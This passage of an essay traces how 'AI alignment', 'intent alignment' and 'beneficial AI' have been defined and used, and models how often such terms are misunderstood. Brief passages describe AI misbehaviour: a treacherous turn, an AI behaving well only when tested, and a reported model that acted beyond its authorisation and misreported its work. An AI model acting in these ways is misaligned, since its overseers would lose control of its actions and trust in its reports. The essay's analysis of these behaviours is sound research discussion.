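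An AI that promotes flourishing could easily end up nagging people or preaching to them. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want people and communities to decide what flourishing means. They distinguish an AI that helps you live up to goals you have authorised it to support from one whose makers choose those goals for you. They would also let people choose an AI that simply follows instructions.

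This safeguard brings positive alignment close to Christiano's narrow definition. He meant "what H wants" in an idealised sense, and an AI that helps a willing user act on her deeper goals is trying to do what she wants in roughly that sense. But Laukkonen and colleagues put "controllability", or getting an AI to do what its user desires, under negative alignment. Intent alignment therefore falls partly under positive alignment and partly under negative alignment.

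Laukkonen and colleagues' vocabulary removes the main reason for the 2018 division. If alignment includes flourishing, a writer no longer needs "beneficial AI" to talk about an AI's good effects, and someone who has learned the narrow sense will misunderstand "alignment research". They also discuss audits and systems of government with many centres of authority, which Bensinger wanted to keep out of the conversation. Dai might welcome the change, because the paper gives human autonomy and the ability to seek the truth a place in the most prestigious field. He might be less happy with the details, because letting someone define flourishing for herself won't protect her if an AI has already corrupted her values.

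### The schemes on four tests

A useful set of names should include one for MIRI's middle subject and should not imply that some problems matter less than others. Outsiders should be able to guess what the names mean, and nobody should have to give up an established use of a word. The table shows how each scheme does on these four tests, with the broad term first where there is one.

| Scheme | Names the middle subject? | Avoids ranking problems? | Can an outsider guess the meaning? | Must anyone give up a use? |
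|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial AI / AI alignment | No | Only if "beneficial AI" earns equal respect | "Beneficial" yes, "alignment" roughly | Yes, those who use "alignment" broadly |
| Outcome alignment / intent alignment | Nearly, as outcome alignment | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Goalcraft / aimability | Yes, as aimability | Yes | "Aimability" yes, "goalcraft" perhaps | Yes, everyone who uses "alignment" |
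| Safe and beneficial AGI / AGI safety / alignment | Nearly, as AGI safety | Mostly | Not that "safety" allows deliberate murder | Yes, those who use "alignment" or "safety" broadly |
| AI existential safety / alignment | No | No, it puts catastrophe first | Partly | Yes, those who use "alignment" for the whole |
| Social alignment / direct alignment | No | Mostly | "Social" perhaps, "direct" no | No |
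| AI safety / alignment or control | No | No, it puts harm before benefit | They will guess, often wrongly | Yes, those who use "alignment" for the whole |
| Positive alignment / negative alignment | No | No, "negative" sounds inferior | "Negative alignment" sounds like misalignment | Yes, those who use "alignment" narrowly |

The column on outsiders is the least certain, because nobody seems to have asked outsiders what these names mean. In the goalcraft essay's Twitter polls on what "alignment" means, respondents split fairly evenly between making AI good and making it aimable. This suggests that the meaning is hard to guess from the word alone, but the polls didn't cover the other names.

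The tests also conflict. The pairs that require nobody to give anything up keep "alignment" and add a word, so "alignment" alone remains as ambiguous as before. "Goalcraft" and "aimability" avoid the ambiguity but replace the one word that people already know. A writer could name all three subjects by mixing the schemes, using "beneficial AI" for the whole, "aimability" for the technical problem and "intent alignment" for motives, but would then have to explain a good deal to readers.

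## Which terms people adopted, and why switching is hard

Dai and Christiano both liked this pair of names in 2018, but neither used it regularly. Christiano started saying "intent alignment" for the narrow problem, while Dai kept defending the broad use of "alignment". People continued to use "beneficial AI" mostly in mission statements and conference titles, where it was already used before the two discussed it.

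### What Christiano and Dai did next

In 2019 Christiano gave a talk at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, and posted its main slide as *AI alignment landscape*. The slide shows where intent alignment fits into "making AI go well". According to a summary for Shah's Alignment Newsletter, the work divides at the top level into alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. The "alignment tax", the extra technical burden of making an AI safe, applies only to the alignment branch. Policy work appears in two places because it can help developers bear that burden and help people handle AI's effects on the world. The newsletter's example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Concerns about publishing it gave researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when to hold models back.

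This is nearly the structure of the 2018 proposal, since alignment is one part of a larger effort that includes policy. But Christiano called the larger effort "making AI go well", not "beneficial AI", and had earlier said that this effort didn't deserve a word of its own. He wrote in the post that he often wished people were clearer about some of these distinctions. Yet his title uses "AI alignment" for the whole map, so someone who saw only the title could easily take the term in its broad sense.

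Christiano also kept using "alignment" without a qualifier in conversation. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said he thought most often about alignment, though AI could go badly in other ways. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what alignment was, Christiano replied that "a little bit more specifically, we could say intent alignment". Readers can't ask for this clarification when a text just says "alignment".

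In 2023 Dai said that Christiano had switched to "intent alignment" after their discussion. Dai wanted everyone to go back to the original, broad definition of "AI alignment", or to say "AI x-safety" (short for existential safety) where the risk of confusion was too great. One of his reasons was that they were writing on a website called the AI Alignment Forum. He didn't propose "beneficial AI" as a name for the broad problem. In a comment under the essay on moral achievement, a writer who is apparently also Dai said they had argued for the broad definition, but "it seems that I've lost that argument", and that they had recently been using "AI safety" and "AI x-safety" interchangeably.

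### An umbrella in 2021

The clearest use of something like the 2018 scheme is in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements they should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. In an appendix titled "Beneficial AI Landscape", the paper uses beneficial AI as the general heading and compares four categories under it: transparent, explainable, aligned and truthful. It contrasts research on all of these with most AI research, which aims to make systems more capable.

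They cite Christiano for "alignment" and adopt his narrow sense, in which an AI's goals and motivations match those of its principal. Having a separate word for each property lets them describe an AI that has one and lacks another. An AI could be aligned but untruthful if it served someone who wanted to deceive people. It could also be truthful but misaligned if it never lied but cared only about maximising its principal's bank balance, and stole from other people's accounts to do so.

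They also compare the four properties. Only alignment would eliminate the risk of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power. Alignment is also the only one that people would have to judge by the AI's internal motives, and the only one that a very simple system can't have.

Their umbrella term, "beneficial AI", covers less than the one Dai wanted. It covers directions for technical research, so the laws and certifying bodies they discuss elsewhere in the paper seem to fall outside it. The term is therefore a fair match for the middle subject, the technical problem MIRI wanted to name.

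They also have trouble keeping to the narrow sense. Within two sentences, they explain that an intent-aligned system may fail to help because it is incompetent, and then say that for most of the discussion they will assume an aligned system "both intends to help and actually does help in practice". They state this assumption openly, and it probably does no harm in an appendix, but it adds competence to a definition that was meant to exclude it.

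The arrangement doesn't seem to have spread. Avital Balwit, one of the paper's eight authors, used "direct" and "social" alignment in her article with Korinek the following year. By 2023 at least one prominent paper had reversed the arrangement. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) uses alignment as the general heading, with robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as its four objectives. Evans and colleagues had placed transparency, which is much the same subject as interpretability, beside alignment rather than under it.

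A more recent example is closer to the 2018 scheme, with alignment as the means and benefit as one of the ends. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a research fund called *The Alignment Project*, and on the fund's front page it describes the purpose of alignment research as keeping advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial to society". Still, AISI uses "beneficial" only as an adjective there, and the fund's name uses "alignment".

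### "Beneficial" in names and missions

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 open letter, called its January 2017 conference at Asilomar "Beneficial AI 2017". The first of the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of that meeting, makes beneficial intelligence the goal of research. The tenth is headed "Value Alignment", and others cover privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race. The principles, which thousands of people have signed, therefore presented alignment as one part of beneficial AI a year before Christiano suggested the same arrangement to Dai.

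Russell also returned to "beneficial", but he used it for a technical goal. A commenter on LessWrong who traced the history of these terms thought that Russell had never used "alignment" consistently. Russell later spoke of "robustly beneficial AI" and "provably beneficial AI", then settled on "the problem of control", a phrase in the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In that book, machines are beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. Engineers can work towards that goal, but it doesn't cover research on wages. Someone who learned "beneficial AI" from Russell could reasonably think that the 2018 proposal's umbrella term names just one of the research programmes under it.

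OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. The company's 2018 charter defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and the company kept this wording when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in 2025. It has also had an alignment team and advertised jobs on it, so it has used both words roughly as Christiano suggested. But "alignment" names a field that people can apply to work in, while the mission describes a result and who should benefit from it.

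### What officials now mean by "alignment"

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as an AI's propensity to "use its capabilities" in a way that fits what people intend, what they value or the norms they hold. Whose intentions and values count varies with the setting: they may belong to developers, users, particular communities or the whole of society. This allows a dozen combinations of standard and group, and the list of groups isn't meant to be complete. The definition is broad enough to cover both Christiano's operator and Russell's human race as the group whose intentions or values count.

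The definition is still narrower than Arbital's. A "propensity" is a tendency, so an AI with good tendencies could be aligned even if it had bad luck. The phrase "use its capabilities" also keeps capability separate, as Christiano wanted. The glossary has no entry for "beneficial AI".

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI literature has many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists still don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice their research deals only with behaviour. Much of it therefore uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

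That is sensible, since researchers can't measure a motive they don't know how to find. But an AI that behaves well only because it knows someone is testing it will pass, which is the case Bostrom warned about in 2014. The working definition also makes alignment hard to tell apart from robustness. The same document defines a robust system as one that keeps behaving as intended in a wide range of circumstances, including when users try to trick it into producing harmful text. If a trick works, the system has failed at robustness and, by the working definition, at alignment too.

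The British government defines alignment in almost the same words, as "making sure AI acts as intended", in its February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The release announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries from AISI's fund, which had grown to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The fund's research priorities show what it means by "alignment" better than the press release does. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lets applicants work on either of two challenges: designing AI systems that don't attempt actions that endanger collective security, or stopping systems from carrying out such actions even if they do attempt them. Only the first is intent alignment. The second includes containment, which Christiano's definition left out, and the two together resemble the wider version that he and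 others had more or less settled on in April 2018. Someone who designs secure boxes for hostile AI could apply for alignment money from this fund, but someone who studies how well-meaning AIs might corrupt human values would have to argue that this threatens collective security.

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. Mint's summary of that report, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, describes alignment as "the degree to which an AI system acts on human intent" and says the model had more problems with it. The model sometimes continued with a project without asking the user's permission, or relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. It also failed to tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain,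 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

These tests compare what a model does with what people told it to do. A model could fail them without harming anyone, so they don't test alignment in the broad sense. They don't quite test Christiano's sense either, because a model that oversteps after misreading its permissions may still be trying to help. Christiano would call that a mistake by an aligned AI. The inaccurate reports are better evidence of a bad motive, since an assistant that wanted to help you would normally want you to know what it had done. But a model might misreport its work because it had lost track of it, and the press accounts don't describe the tests in enough detail to rule this out.

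OpenAI measured more than how well GPT-6.1 Astra does its job. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become more capable at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where an AI stops before finishing the work. By the standard of task reliability that Jha and colleagues describe, it was arguably better aligned than its predecessor, but OpenAI still decided not to release it.

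Jain described the choice as a trade-off. A model that pushes through obstacles is more likely to push through one that its user put there on purpose. But users also intend the model to finish the work, so "acts as intended" covers both sides of the trade-off. The model had moved closer to its users' intentions in one respect and further from them in another, so OpenAI had to name the respects, such as "scope authorization", to explain its decision.

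### Nobody has counted the phrases

I don't know of any count of how often papers use "beneficial AI" and "AI alignment" from year to year, but Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in AI safety research from 2015 onwards. They describe the field as work on techniques for building AI "beneficial for humans" and identify value alignment as its most important long-term topic. Like the 2018 proposal, they treat alignment as part of the broader problem of making AI beneficial, but they call the field "AI safety".

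*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also dates the growth from about 2015. Its reviewers read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers, coded 85 of them in full, and saw a generally rising trend. Because they were looking for papers on value alignment, their result doesn't show whether that phrase became more common relative to others.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports what safety researchers study. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theoretical work that filled most of MIRI's 2014 agenda, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Some years had fewer than 50 papers, so their shares are unstable, and a falling share may not mean fewer papers. The figures also count topics, so they don't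 measure which terms researchers used.

Still, they bear on Christiano's rule that the majority's meaning should keep the word, because the majority's meaning changes over the years. Most people who now write about "alignment" probably came to it through training chat models. If so, the majority may no longer mean what either Christiano or Dai meant in 2018. To check, someone would have to read a sample of papers from each year and judge what the writers meant, because counting uses of "AI alignment" doesn't distinguish between its senses.

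### Why a welcome switch may not happen

By the time Christiano made his offer, people had already used "alignment" in the names of projects. Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, and the AI Alignment Forum took its name that July. In April 2020, Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment". The old phrase was very close to the one Dai had suggested for the narrow problem. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out six months later.

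These names make the word "alignment" hard to give up or narrow, even though none of them commits anyone to a definition. The Alignment Forum publishes work on much more than AI motives, so if its members adopted the narrow sense, they would have to rename the site or explain why most of the problems people discuss there might not belong. A government fund has even less reason to change terms, since its applicants have already learned to call their work "alignment".

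Old texts also make switching hard. Even if every living writer switched tomorrow, students would still read Yudkowsky's Arbital page and Christiano's own 2017 document, which both use the broad sense. Writers also can't change the copies of their work that other people have quoted.

Nobody has the authority to decide which terms people use, either. Astronomers had a body that could vote on the definition of a planet in 2006, and textbooks adopted the result even though many people disliked it. Alignment research has no such body. Funders and the people who write official glossaries probably have the most influence, and they have mostly chosen "as intended", which is neither Dai's meaning nor Christiano's. Teachers are still free to use other terms, and an economist who teaches the subject at Smith College prefers "AI safety" because it is clearer to people who don't know the issues.

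A phrase needs more than merit to spread. The LessWrong commenter found "value alignment" in a 2002 paper by Shapiro and Shachter that had only 18 citations. The phrase caught on more than a decade later, when people with many readers started using it.

A term can also lose its precise meaning as it becomes popular. In a comment on Krueger's 2023 post, someone who appears to be Krueger said that "AI safety" had been a fairly successful bid for mainstream acceptance, which diluted the term until people needed another one. Another commenter thought that any word for catastrophic risk would be diluted too unless the idea itself became mainstream, and that even "catastrophic risk" could come to mean dozens of deaths when the speaker meant billions. If they are right, "beneficial AI" would also become less clear if many people used it.

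### How often two people would misunderstand each other

Some simple arithmetic, using invented numbers, helps explain why people wait for others to switch. Suppose "alignment" has only two senses, narrow and broad, and each person always uses the same one. A share $p$ of speakers and the same share of listeners use the narrow sense. Speakers and listeners meet at random, and nobody explains the word or infers its meaning from context.

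The two mismatch if the speaker has the narrow sense and the listener the broad one, which happens with probability $p(1-p)$, or if it is the other way round, which is equally likely. The total is

$$2p(1-p)$$

| Share using the narrow sense | Mismatch, no qualifiers | Mismatch if half of all uses carry a clear qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

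If adoption of a new usage in a community goes from 10% to 90%, most members have changed their habits, but misunderstandings are as common as they were at the start. Along the way, at 50%, half of all conversations go wrong. The switch reduces confusion only if nearly everyone makes it.

Switching looks even worse to one person deciding alone. If 10% of listeners use the narrow sense, a speaker who uses the broad one is misunderstood by 10% of them, and switching would raise that to 90%. She might prefer that everyone used the narrow sense and still be right not to switch first. Dai's 2018 condition that everyone be able to coordinate was therefore a serious one.

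The assumption that speakers and listeners have the same habits is generous. Let $s$ be the share of speakers who use the narrow sense and $t$ the share of listeners. The mismatch is then

$$s(1-t) + t(1-s)$$

If 90% of researchers but only 20% of the public used the narrow sense, a researcher and a member of the public would misunderstand each other 74% of the time. If even more researchers adopted the narrow sense, this would happen more often.

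People mostly talk to colleagues who share their vocabulary. Suppose the community is evenly divided between two usages. If people met at random, the two speakers would differ in usage in 50% of conversations. If instead 80% of conversations are between people from the same side and only the other 20% are random, that figure falls to 10%. The people who could most easily change the word therefore rarely notice the trouble it causes. Some mismatches also cause little trouble, as when a specialist in the narrow problem says she works on alignment.

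Qualifiers change the arithmetic in a more useful way. If a share $q$ of uses come with a qualifier that listeners always understand, as "intent alignment" is meant to, only the rest can go wrong:

$$(1-q) \times 2p(1-p)$$

In an evenly divided community, writers would have to qualify the word about 64% of the time to cut the mismatch to 18%, the level that 90% agreement would give. If a fifth of listeners missed or forgot the qualifier and assumed their own meaning, qualifying half of all uses would leave a mismatch of 30%, not 25%. Filan's question to Christiano suggests that writers who know the difference still leave the qualifier out. But any writer can start adding it now, and it helps their own readers even if no other writer does the same.
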